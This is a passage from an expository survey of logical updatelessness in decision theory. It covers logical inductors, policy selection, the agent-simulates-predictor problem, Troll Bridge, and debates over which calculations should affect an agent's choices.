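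An agent that gave equal weight to the even and odd theories would still accept the ordinary bet without calculating the digit. To prevent this, Slepnev had the agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an action. The best program for the ordinary bet calculates the digit and then decides, while the best program for counterfactual mugging pays.

Slepnev considered this attempt successful, "given a suitable prior", though he acknowledged that it might be wrong. Someone still has to supply the agent with the list of theories and their weights. A designer who knows that a certain digit will matter can include one theory for each possible value, but an agent that meets a new problem needs a general way to decide which mathematical facts to treat as open.

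### Thin priors and inductors that know pi

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen sets out what such a general method must provide. He describes an agent's probabilities as part of a "caring measure", which determines how much weight the agent gives each possible world in its decisions. When an agent calculates that a digit is even, it stops giving weight to worlds where the digit is odd. Its later self then has different goals from its earlier self, so the earlier self has a reason to restrain the later one.

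Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin logical prior. The agent must be able to compute it to greater precision without the prior absorbing new mathematical facts. The prior must also contain enough knowledge to predict what different policies would lead to, and it must let the agent benefit from later calculations. These requirements are in tension, since predicting the consequences of a policy usually takes mathematics. He asks how anyone can "meta-think" without doing any actual thinking.

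A thin prior can include some mathematical facts from the outset, and the agent will refuse to pay in gambles that depend on them. Only facts it learns later create a conflict between its earlier and later selves.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a small prior. A small prior is a limited set of beliefs that an agent computes once and uses to decide what to calculate next. An agent with a small prior is probably stable, but only in the trivial sense that it keeps doing whatever seemed best at one early moment, so a designer can infer little from this about how the agent will behave. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if its designers understood it well and it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later calculations.

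Universal inductors seemed a promising way to build a thin prior. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) requires that no efficient betting strategy can exploit these prices. A universal inductor is a similar market that receives no theorems. It assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and can be used to reason about PA only if someone conditions it on PA's theorems. Researchers hoped an agent could choose its policy using the probabilities from before this conditioning, when the inductor seemed to contain no mathematical knowledge.

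The attempt failed because a universal inductor can learn the digits of pi without connecting them to PA. A short program can print the digits of pi, so the infinite string has a simple description. A string that matches pi for a million digits and then differs takes longer to describe, so the inductor gives it a lower probability. After seeing enough initial digits of pi, a well-developed inductor will therefore predict distant digits correctly. The agent in the gamble needs to be uncertain about the result of a calculation, but the inductor is uncertain which mathematical theory applies.

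The trading programs cause this. Early on, none of them has had time to calculate a distant binary digit, so the probability that it is 1 is about one half. Later, some of them have calculated it, and their trades move the price close to 0 or 1. Benson-Tilsen points out that the inductor learns the fact without anyone entering it as evidence. The inductor then can't give a sensible answer about what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

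### Averaging over many digits

Demski tried to avoid needing such a prior in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). His agent considers a series of gambles that use consecutive digits of pi, instead of imagining that one digit is different. About half the digits are even, so an agent that always pays earns an average of $45 per gamble and one that always refuses earns nothing. The agent can know every digit in the series and still see that paying is the better strategy.

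The agent compares a finite set of strategies by their average payoffs so far. It keeps its current strategy until another has a higher average by more than a small margin, *ε*. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average payoff comes within *ε* of the best strategy's, provided that the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear. If an early mistake has permanent effects, the agent ignores them when it chooses.

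The result depends on which series of problems the agent considers. If it considers only the gambles with even digits, paying loses $10 every time, so refusing is better. If a fraction *p* of the digits are even, paying earns an average of $100 − $110*p* per gamble. An agent that assigns probability *p* to a single digit being even calculates the same expected gain, so choosing the series amounts to choosing a prior. Demski suggested preferring broader series when there is no reason to do otherwise, but did not expect to find a universal series.

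The agent also needs to know what it would have earned with a strategy it didn't use. Demski assumed that a trusted formal system could work this out, and doubted that the approach would work without one. In ASP, the system would have to determine what the predictor would have done if the agent had been a one-boxer, which Drescher's agent gets wrong.

### When the predictor rewards a way of thinking

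*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether the logical version of counterfactual mugging is a reasonable test. Its example is a gamble on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, the agent chooses whether to pay $1. If the digit is 1, the agent receives $2 if it would have paid on a 0.

A universal inductor that already knows the digit does surprisingly well. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay, because it would lose real money. If the digit is 1, it adopts the policy of paying on a 0, because it will never have to pay. The predictor then rewards it. This works only if the predictor leaves the inductor's knowledge of the true digit intact when it imagines a 0, so that the imagined agent can tell that its world is impossible and pay.

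Some of the inductor's trading programs calculate pi by familiar methods, some by encrypted ones, and others estimate it from random samples or check their own work for tampering. To fool the inductor, a predictor would have to change the digit in all of these calculations, which would mean altering more and more of mathematics. A predictor that changes only the obvious calculations will fool some agents and not others.

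Suppose the true digit is 1, and two agents with the same policy differ only in how their inductors calculate the digit. The first uses obscure methods that the predictor overlooks. In the imagined world where the digit is 0, it still believes the digit is 1, so it pays, and the predictor rewards it in reality. The second uses familiar methods that the predictor edits, so in the imagined world it believes the digit is 0, refuses to pay, and gets nothing in reality. Because the predictor rewards the first agent for how it thinks, the problem is unfair in Yudkowsky's sense.

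Like Demski and colleagues, the essay proposes that an agent should act on every fact that the predictor keeps the same when it imagines the alternative. Take a gamble with the same stakes on a random bit. A second, auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first 75% of the time. The agent can look at the auxiliary bit before choosing its policy:

```
don't look, always pay:       1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.50
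look, and pay only after a 1: 1/2 × (3/4 × $2 − 1/4 × $1) = $0.625
```

Looking is worth 12.5 cents if the auxiliary bit stays the same in the world the predictor imagines. If the bit could be different there, the agent should choose its policy without using it. This is close to Good's theorem, with policies in place of acts. On this view, a logically updateless agent is trying to control the calculation the predictor performs, so it doesn't have to care about impossible worlds.

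In ASP, the predictor doesn't take its own output as given when it predicts the agent's choice, since that output is what it is trying to find. So the agent should not let the output change its choice, though it can use other mathematics that the predictor takes for granted. The predictor also doesn't need to imagine a false mathematical fact, because it is reasoning about what the agent will really do. A reader commenting on Demski's post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) suggests that ASP may be a better test of updateless policies than the gamble on pi, where it is unclear whether the agent should be able to discover the true digit.

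### Attempts since 2023

In their 2023 work on logical updatelessness, Soto and Demski specified extra conditions on a logical inductor that allow a form of updateless decision theory. Demski and colleagues later judged the resulting theory "not a very good one". Soto wrote in 2024 that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness did not look likely to exist.

In 2025, Demski and colleagues described Eisenstat's modification of logical induction, which gives the agent something closer to a prior. The modification adds rules for the probabilities of sentences long enough to list all of the inductor's current prices. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's market will have a certain list of prices, it must adopt the probabilities on that list. Its probability for any statement today must also equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is.

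For example, an agent that gives a digit a 50% chance of being even might expect that probability to be either 90% or 10% tomorrow, with equal chances. If it becomes 90%, the agent has in effect observed one of two possible sets of probabilities. It can still rank its policies from its earlier position, when both sets were possible, as an updateless agent does after seeing a coin land.

The rules allow useless beliefs. An agent can satisfy them by being certain that prices will never change, which means it gives any actual change a probability of zero. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what its policies would lead to. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions for this, such as requiring that the agent's beliefs about all numbers also affect its beliefs about particular ones, but they have not proved that these conditions are enough.

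Other recent work lets the agent revise its prior to some extent. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a concrete proposal, intended mainly for AI systems that have to learn human values. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, it acts on its updated beliefs as usual. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback.

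In the gamble on pi, whether the agent pays depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. Suppose that "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses. The fallback is to refuse to pay, which yields nothing under either hypothesis. Paying yields $100 under the odd hypothesis but loses $10 under the even one, so there is no agreement and the agent refuses. If a second gamble on the same digit reverses the roles, paying in both yields a net $90 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays. If a single hypothesis covers both possibilities, the original gamble alone has an expected gain of $45, so the agent pays.

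These proposals don't settle which mathematical facts the prior should contain. In *Coherent Care*, Demski still treats this as a main open question for updateless decision theory. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid the question because they need only the agent's current beliefs. For ASP, the prior has to leave the predictor's output uncertain but include enough mathematics to show that a weak predictor can recognize a simple rule to take one box.

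## Choosing a policy with a small amount of reasoning

In policy selection, the agent thinks for a short time, then uses its beliefs at that point to choose a program. The program determines how the agent uses everything it works out later. These early beliefs take the place of the special prior that logical updatelessness seems to need.

### Beliefs as market prices

In this proposal, the agent's beliefs are the prices in a logical inductor, a betting market on mathematical statements. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. Each day a slow theorem-prover outputs more theorems, the trading programs place bets, and the inductor sets new prices.

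*Logical Induction* requires that no trader can exploit the prices, which roughly means that no trader computing its bets in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time here means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the day's number. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large *n*. A trader that sold one share a day would collect 30 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 20 cents a day on average for ever. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

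The algorithm can find such prices because for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, the algorithm combines a larger set of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would buy or sell almost nothing.

These guarantees concern the long run. The definition allows absurd prices for the first thousand days, because traders can make only a finite profit from them. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions to spend time on.

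### Why random exploration fails

The simplest agent with a logical inductor runs the inductor for as many steps as it can. It then calculates its expected payoff conditional on taking each action, and takes the action with the highest one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that one rich trader can mislead this agent in a choice between $5 and $10. The trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, with the bet cancelled if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back and can do the same the next day.

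A common fix is exploration, which makes the agent act at random in a small share of rounds. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses its bet, and the prices improve. But exploration gives misleading results in ASP because the predictor can't predict when the agent will explore.

For example, suppose the amount the predictor puts in the closed box is $1,000,000 times the probability it assigns to the agent one-boxing. Suppose also that the agent explores in 1% of rounds, and in those rounds picks each action equally often.

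| What the agent normally does | Predictor's probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 99.5% | $995,000 | $996,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.5% | $5,000 | $6,000 |

In either row, the agent's experiments show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An agent that starts in the top row therefore learns to take both boxes and ends up in the bottom row, where it normally gets $6,000 instead of $995,000. The large reward depends on which action the predictor expects, but the experiments measure what an action pays when the predictor didn't expect it.

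In Garrabrant's example, the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. He noted that a much more powerful predictor would remove the difficulty, because it could foresee each experiment and reward the agent for the modest choice in that same round, so the agent would learn to be modest. The predictor in ASP can't do this because it is weaker than the agent.

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes that the agent experiment in a way that others can foresee. But if the agent can foresee its own experiments too, it again has no reliable beliefs about the actions it knows it won't take. The post solves this by letting an earlier state of the inductor make the choice. Experiments can look random to this state and still be predictable to anyone who runs the inductor a little longer, including a predictor far weaker than the full agent.

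### The formula

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this idea into a definite procedure. In slightly adapted notation, it is:

```
m         =  f(n)
best_n    =  the p in S_n with the highest  E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy_n  =  a random member of S_n   if explore_n
             best_n                   otherwise
A(n)      =  policy_n( P_n )
```

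| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The problem's number in a series of similar ones, and the number of steps of reasoning the agent can afford in it |
| *f*(*n*), or *m* | The number of steps before the agent chooses a policy, far smaller than *n* |
| P_n | All the inductor's prices after *n* steps |
| S_n | The policies the agent considers, each a program that takes P_n as input and returns an action |
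| E_m( … \| … ) | The payoff expected from the prices after only *m* steps, supposing that the statement after the bar is true |
| U(x) | The payoff in problem number *x* |
| policy(x) | The policy the agent uses in problem number *x* |
| explore_n | A condition that occasionally holds and that the prices after *m* steps can't predict |
| A(n) | The action the agent takes |

The agent runs the inductor for *m* steps and uses the resulting prices to pick a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full *n* steps and gives the final prices to the policy, which returns an action.

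The formula evaluates policies for an unspecified problem *x* because *n* may be too large for the early prices to cover. Suppose *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* to base 2, rounded up. If *n* is 1,000,000, then *m* is 20, as it is for every number from 524,289 to 1,048,576. The agent picks the policy it expects to do best in a problem somewhere in that range. This loses little because the policy can use the true value of *n* when it runs.

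One available policy is the ordinary rule of taking whichever action looks best after *n* steps. The agent will choose this policy for a chess problem, where more thought is simply useful. Another policy, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the final prices assign to the other player cooperating. This policy uses the long calculation without letting it lead directly to defection.

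The set of policies has to grow with *n* so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast, because an agent that compares many poorly understood policies tends to pick one whose payoff it has overestimated. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can profit from this pattern by betting against all the policies priced near the top, which corrects their prices. Demski didn't work out the exact rate, but thought it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

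### The agent-simulates-predictor problem

In the models based on proofs, the agent can search further than the predictor but has weaker axioms. With logical inductors the difference in axioms disappears, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger theories. Demski therefore describes ASP with a single measure of power, the number of steps an inductor runs. The agent's inductor runs for *n* steps and the predictor's for *g*(*n*), which is fewer.

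As an invented example, let *n* be 1,000,000, *g*(*n*) be 1,000 and *f*(*n*) be 20. Suppose the beliefs after 20 steps are already sensible.

1. After 20 steps, the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it expects the predictor to work out which policy it chooses. It expects a full box if it chooses "take one box, whatever the final prices are", and an empty one if it chooses to follow the final prices. It chooses the one-box policy.
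2. The predictor repeats those 20 steps within its 1,000 and finds the same policy. The policy ignores its input, so the predictor can tell what it will do without running the inductor for a million steps. It fills the box.
3. The agent runs all 1,000,000 steps, which include everything the predictor did. It now knows that the box is full. It hands this knowledge to the policy, which takes one box.

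The agent gets $1,000,000. Exploration no longer misleads it, because the predictor can also repeat the steps that determine when the agent explores. When the agent tries a policy at random, the contents of the box change with the policy.

*f*(*n*) has to be much smaller than *g*(*n*) for this to work. If the predictor needs ten steps to reproduce each of the agent's steps, it can reproduce a 20-step choice in 200 steps and has 800 of its 1,000 left to analyze the policy. If the agent took 500 steps to choose, the predictor would need 5,000 and couldn't finish. If the agent took more than 1,000, it could work out the prediction before choosing a policy, and it would choose one that takes both boxes.

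The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, and another that fills it in proportion to its confidence. Let *r* be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose the predictor estimates *r* exactly. The agent's expected payoffs are:

```
95% cutoff, r at least 0.95:  $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000
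95% cutoff, r below 0.95:                  (1 − r) × $1,000
box filled in proportion:     r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000
```

| Probability of taking one box | 95% cutoff | Filled in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500 | $500,500 |
| 96% | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor uses a cutoff, the agent does best by one-boxing just often enough to get the box filled. It needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't compute, because otherwise the predictor would know what the agent will do in each round. One-boxing 96% of the time gains the agent an average of only $40 over always one-boxing, which isn't worth the risk if the chance that the predictor's estimate falls below the cutoff is more than about 1 in 25,000. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its estimate, every percentage point of two-boxing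 costs the agent $9,990, so it always takes one box.

An agent that declines to compute stops after its first 20 steps, whereas this agent finishes the whole calculation. It can therefore open the locked boxes that Mennen's algorithm can't, by choosing the policy "find the code, then open only the closed box".

Policy selection is a limited form of logical updatelessness. The agent chooses a policy using everything it learns in its first *f*(*n*) steps, and later results affect its action only as that policy specifies. *Doubts about Updatelessness* contrasts this partial version with full updatelessness, and questions whether anyone can achieve the full version.

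### Troll Bridge

Exploration makes policy selection work in ASP, but leaves it open to another problem, Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses because it judges crossing to be best is safe, so it seems that it should cross.

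Demski, who credits the main ideas to Sam Eisenstat, sketched a proof that an agent using policy selection eventually refuses to cross. For some large *n*, let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in round *n*, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of C by step *f*(*n*).
2. The early prices then value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy is one that stays.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so C is true.
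4. The agent can therefore prove that if it has a proof of C by step *f*(*n*), then C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove C itself. From then on, it crosses only when it explores.

A smaller *f* only postpones this, because any *f* that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof. If the agent needs 10,000 steps to find the proof, and *f* is the logarithm to base 2, it finds it when *n* is about 2^10,000, which no real agent would reach. But Demski's claims for policy selection in ASP also concern what happens as *n* grows without limit, so the failure matters as much as the success.

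*Troll Bridge*, a fuller account of the problem, describes an agent that uses a logical inductor without policy selection. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting its reward in nearly every round, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. In a related version for an agent that respects every proof, the reward is 0 for staying, 10 for a safe crossing and −0.000001 for an explosion. The agent still refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would explode, not because it is weighing a risk.

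One commenter found this reasoning sane, since an agent that can cross only for a bad reason should not cross. A reply compared it to rejecting a chess move because only a mad player would make it. The player has to work out what the move leads to before calling it mad. Otherwise the player may be reasoning in a circle, avoiding the move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

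Paul Christiano doubted that the proof works. He suggested considering an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the money trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that in some inductors the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, which would ruin the trader at once.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) followed up on the suggestion for an agent that chooses actions directly. It found that the version with price jumps probably fails, and that the standard version seems able to fail too. The standard algorithm limits a trader's bets by how much the trader could lose. A bet on a proved statement can't lose, so once a proof of C appeared, a trader could bet on C without limit and overwhelm the rich trader.

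The post therefore caps the size of each trade, which can make the second step of the proof fail. It also adds a rich trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. Other traders can push the price down only by selling shares to this trader, and nearly all of those shares later pay $1. The sellers lose money on average, so they are unlikely to become rich enough to succeed. The agent would keep crossing even if a proof of C appeared, so it can no longer derive C from assuming that it has a proof of C.

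This repair is far from general. Its designer gave one trader a fortune because crossing was known to be the right answer, and the argument assumes that theorems appear in an order that doesn't favour explosions. It also relies on a plausible but unproved claim about gamblers who play a losing game against a much richer opponent. The capped market isn't strictly a logical inductor, although the post argues that it keeps all the good properties proved for logical inductors.

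### How long to think before choosing

Even where policy selection gives the right answer in the long run, someone still has to choose *f*. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" for this reason. The agent has to choose its policy late enough for its beliefs to make sense, but before it learns whatever should not affect the choice. The method does not establish that such a point exists, or where it is. The table compares three possible choices of *f*.

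| *f*(*n*) | Steps before choosing when *n* is 1,000,000 | Value of *n* needed for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 2 | 20 | About 10^301 |
| Cube root | 100 | 1 billion |
| Square root | 1,000 | 1 million |

The predictor in the example has 1,000 steps and needs ten to reproduce each of the agent's, so the square root fails. The cube root leaves the predictor no steps for analyzing the policy. The logarithm leaves it plenty, but an agent would need 10^301 steps of computing power before it could use 1,000 of them to choose its policy. A designer who knew *g* could choose a function in between, but an agent may meet many predictors of different strengths.

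The example also assumed that the inductor's beliefs after 20 steps were sensible, which the theory of logical induction doesn't guarantee. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the very beginning and decide then what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough for the agent to recognize such problems or handle them sensibly. He added that an agent can't just sort information into facts to ignore and facts to use, because it often needs a more detailed rule for responding to what it finds.

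At the other extreme, some facts are so easy to calculate that the agent learns them before it chooses. This happens with an easy digit of pi in logical counterfactual mugging. It also happens in ASP if the predictor is a one-line program that a capable predictor wrote to record its conclusion. A slower-growing *f* would handle more of these cases, but the agent would be acting on cruder beliefs.

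Sometimes no *f* is small enough. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that the agent will plant flowers. Planting flowers is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. If the inductor's early probabilities leave open whether the agent exists, the agent sees that flower-planting policies are correlated with being created, and it chooses one. But if the inductor's starting axioms include facts about the agent, the agent may know that it exists before it has compared any policies, and then planting flowers looks like a pure loss.

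Wei Dai had earlier proposed letting the agent decide how long to think. In a January 2011 email, which he later published in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he described an agent that chooses both which program to become and when to become it. The agent interrupts its reasoning at regular intervals to consider what would happen if it immediately became each possible program. One of these programs continues the reasoning and repeats this check later.

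Dai's motivating case was a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent A with 10^100 steps of computation and an agent B with vastly more. B simulates A, treats A's choice as settled, and defects. Dai thought A should instead turn itself into a program K, which cooperates only if both agents turn into K within a time limit. When B simulates this, it learns that A will defect unless B also becomes K, so B becomes K and both cooperate.

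Dai called this theory UDT 2 and believed that it also solves ASP, though he later said he wasn't very happy with it. Christiano asked whether policy selection improves on it. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition and UDT 2 doesn't, but that he knew of no problem on which policy selection would be expected to succeed and UDT 2 to fail. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observes that the two are similar, since an agent with a fixed *f* can always choose the policy of thinking longer before it settles on anything else.

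The same post describes another pressure on *f* when several agents select policies. Each agent wants to settle its policy first, so that the others have to respond to it. This gives the agents a reason to think less and less before choosing, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action.

### Adding more layers

After choosing a policy, the agent keeps it. Demski thought the policy probably would not choose to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same. He didn't prove this. He would have preferred an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy as it learned more and still be reflectively stable, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to lead to one.

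Richard Ngo suggested applying the method to itself. The agent would first run its inductor for *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps and use the resulting beliefs to decide how its beliefs after *f*(*n*) steps should choose the policy. The policy would then use the beliefs after *n* steps. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a longer chain of such decisions, but noted that someone still has to specify the earliest stage that can safely be given any power.

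In the example with a million steps, *f*(*n*) is 20, so *f*(*f*(*n*)) is only 5. With the extra layer, an inductor that has run for five steps would make the most important decision. The layer lets the agent set aside some facts it would learn between steps 5 and 20, but only if five steps are enough to recognize which facts those are.

Demski replied that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside, because an agent that sets aside too many may give up control to beings that people don't believe exist, and one that sets aside too few may miss chances to cooperate.

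Martín Soto, who had tried adding layers in his work with Demski, agreed that they can help in particular cases. Each layer gives the agent another chance to avoid acting on a harmful result, but it also moves the first decision earlier, when the agent is more likely to make a silly one. The designer also still has to choose how fast *f* should grow. Soto concluded that no general method can find the right *f*, because an agent can't know which information to set aside unless it has thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs. He thought some functions might still work well for the problems that agents meet in practice.

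## Whether calculations should be allowed to change one's choices

Soto's doubt about finding the right *f* is part of a wider disagreement. An agent that thinks for long enough will work out some things that should change what it does and others, such as the prediction in ASP, that should not. Researchers disagree about whether the agent can tell these apart in advance and whether it should try.

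Yudkowsky holds that an updateless agent can safely learn anything. Soto replies that this is true only if the agent's early beliefs were good enough to guide its response. A commenter on Soto's 2024 post proposed a simpler rule, under which the agent is updateless about observations but lets every calculation affect its choices. The table shows what each view implies for an agent that can do all the relevant calculations.

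| How the agent treats calculations | ASP | Ordinary bet on a digit of pi | Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds as a well-informed earlier self would have wished | Takes one box | Calculates, then decides | Pays |
| Responds as a badly informed earlier self would have wished | May take both boxes | May bet without calculating | May refuse |
| Updates on every calculation | Takes both boxes | Calculates, then decides | Refuses |

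### Learning without being harmed by it

Yudkowsky sees no reason for an updateless agent to avoid learning any fact, because such an agent responds to everything it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. It never accepted that the rational choice is whatever looks best after learning the fact.

He allowed one exception, in which another agent punishes people just for knowing something. He thought the punisher would have to lose by this, since it shouldn't be possible to profit from such perverse behaviour. An insurer that profits by refusing cover to anyone who has taken a genetic test isn't a real counterexample. It refuses these people because those with good results tend not to buy. A customer who would buy the same cover after any result is no worse for the insurer than one who never took the test, so turning that customer away only loses a sale.

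This defence works if the insurer can recognize such a customer. Similarly, if the predictor in ASP can recognize one-boxers only among agents that stay ignorant, an agent does better by staying ignorant. It is unclear whether this predictor would count as perverse in Yudkowsky's sense, because ASP gives the predictor nothing to gain or lose.

Another participant in the discussion suggested using any fear of information to find mistakes in how an agent makes decisions. If an agent calculates that learning a fact would cost it money, it can also see from the calculation what it would do wrong after learning the fact, and correct that response in advance. At worst, it can do whatever it would have done without knowing the fact. In ASP, the mistake is taking the second box, and the correction is a rule against taking it.

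### Soto's argument against a general rule

Soto accepts this, but objects that the earlier self must still decide which results may affect later actions. An agent whose action depends on what it works out about another player can respond well to that player, but the other player may foresee this and exploit it, which can give both a motive to commit themselves before they learn about each other. His argument can be set out as follows:

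1. Some results are useful to an agent only if they can change its choice, while others make it worse off if they can.
2. The agent therefore needs a procedure for deciding which results may change its choice.
3. If the procedure draws on all the results, the choice already depends on the ones that the agent should have set aside.
4. If the procedure doesn't draw on them, it has to rely on the agent's early beliefs, which may be wrong.
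5. So no procedure makes the right decision from every starting point.

The first premise needs a small correction, because the same result can be useful in one situation and harmful in another. In Soto's example, an agent expects to need the trillionth digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for it. The agent can plan to calculate the digit when asked and then forget it, so that it still pays in a gamble on the same digit. The conflict arises when the agent can't foresee how it will use a result.

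The third premise is the weakest. A procedure can read a result without letting every part of it change the choice, as policy selection does with the code for the locked boxes. Someone replying to another of Soto's posts pointed out that such an agent only delays using what it knows. With this delay, ASP becomes like the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into the closed box.

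Soto's conclusion still holds despite this reply, because the agent still has to choose the policy without using the results. The fourth premise is relevant here, and it is hard to deny but weak. Every method of reasoning fails from some starting point. One commenter mentioned Yudkowsky's example of an agent that expects things to happen less the more often it has seen them, so its beliefs get further from the truth with each observation. Soto agreed that the problem might be solvable for the beliefs agents are likely to have, even though it isn't solvable for all possible beliefs.

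Bad early beliefs are more dangerous for an agent that is updateless about mathematics than for an ordinary agent, which can correct a mistaken calculation and act on the correction. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth objects that the updateless agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

For example, suppose an agent quickly adopts the rule "take one box, whatever I calculate" because it thinks the predictor can probably recognize such a rule. It later proves that the predictor is a one-line program that always returns "two boxes". If it follows the rule, it gets nothing, while an agent that acted on the proof would get $1,000. It could have allowed for this by adding "unless the predictor ignores me" to the rule, but only if it had thought of the possibility beforehand.

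Wyeth suggests that a carefully built prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart enough to judge them, but doesn't know of such a prior. A 2023 LessWrong post describes a related conflict for agents that think of possibilities they hadn't considered before. It defines two properties, doing what looks best in advance and being safe from exploitation, and shows that in general an agent can't have both.

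### Recognizing which results to set aside

Demski and colleagues describe when an updateless agent would behave as if it had updated. Let *r* stand for the possible results of a calculation, of which exactly one is correct, and let φ be the statement that the agent responds to one of them in a certain way. The expected payoff is then:

```
E(U | φ)  =  sum over r of  P(r | φ) × E(U | φ, r)
```

The agent can treat a result as settled if φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the results, or on what it expects to earn after the other results. Its response then matters only where that result is correct, so it can choose whatever is best there. The condition separates the standard examples:

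| Problem | Does the response to one result change the probabilities of the results? | Does it change the payoff after another result? | Can the agent treat the result as settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet on a digit | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging with a digit | No | Yes | No |
| ASP | Yes | No | No |

In ASP, an agent that plans to take both boxes if its calculation outputs "one box" makes that output less likely. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would refuse to pay if the digit were even loses the reward it would have received if the digit were odd.

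This is a general rule, but it doesn't refute Soto, because the agent has to fill in the table from its early beliefs. If those beliefs already included the prediction, the agent would answer "no" to both questions about ASP and take both boxes.

An agent may also be unable to tell early on how hard a calculation is. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* showed this with a proof-based agent facing counterfactual mugging. The agent searches short proofs, and the predictor searches medium-length ones, which are long enough to cover the agent's whole run. Only a long proof can settle the digit that decides the outcome. If the digit comes out one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it comes out the other way, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it can prove that the agent would have paid.

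The agent finds a short proof of what paying leads to in both cases, and it pays. But it never finds out what refusing leads to, because short proofs can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit has the value for which the predictor doesn't ask. If such a proof existed, the predictor could prove "if I ask, the agent pays" about every agent, since a false condition implies anything, and it would also reward agents that refuse. The agent therefore makes the right choice only because it has no other outcome to compare with that of paying. A reply suggested that an agent reasoning with probabilities could guess from experience that the digit is hard to calculate.

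Even with good guesses, it is unclear how much mathematics the agent should use. The same discussion includes a gamble on whether a large number is prime. In an invented example, a formula produces a 100-digit number. If the number isn't prime, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is prime, the predictor pays the agent $1,500, provided the agent would have handed over the $10 if it weren't prime.

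| What the agent uses | Probability that the number is prime | Value of being willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 2 | $745 |
| How common primes of this size are | About 1 in 230 | −$3.44 |
| Also, that the number is odd | About 1 in 115 | $3.12 |
| Also, that it isn't a multiple of 3 | About 1 in 77 | $9.67 |
| Also, that it is a multiple of 7 | 0 | −$10 |

Whether the agent should pay depends on where it stops, and the mathematics doesn't single out any of these rows as the right place. Demski thought an agent should ignore enough logical facts to pay in gambles like this, but not so many that it stops understanding the problem. He saw no clear line between enough and too many.

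### Updating on every calculation

The commenter's rule avoids the search for that line. It amounts to keeping Dai's original theory and accepting its loss in ASP.

The commenter stopped there for two reasons. The rule never discourages an agent from thinking clearly, and it still allows cooperation in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. It also doesn't need a logical prior, which nobody has yet built satisfactorily. The commenter knew that the agent would do badly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but saw no reason to expect many of them.

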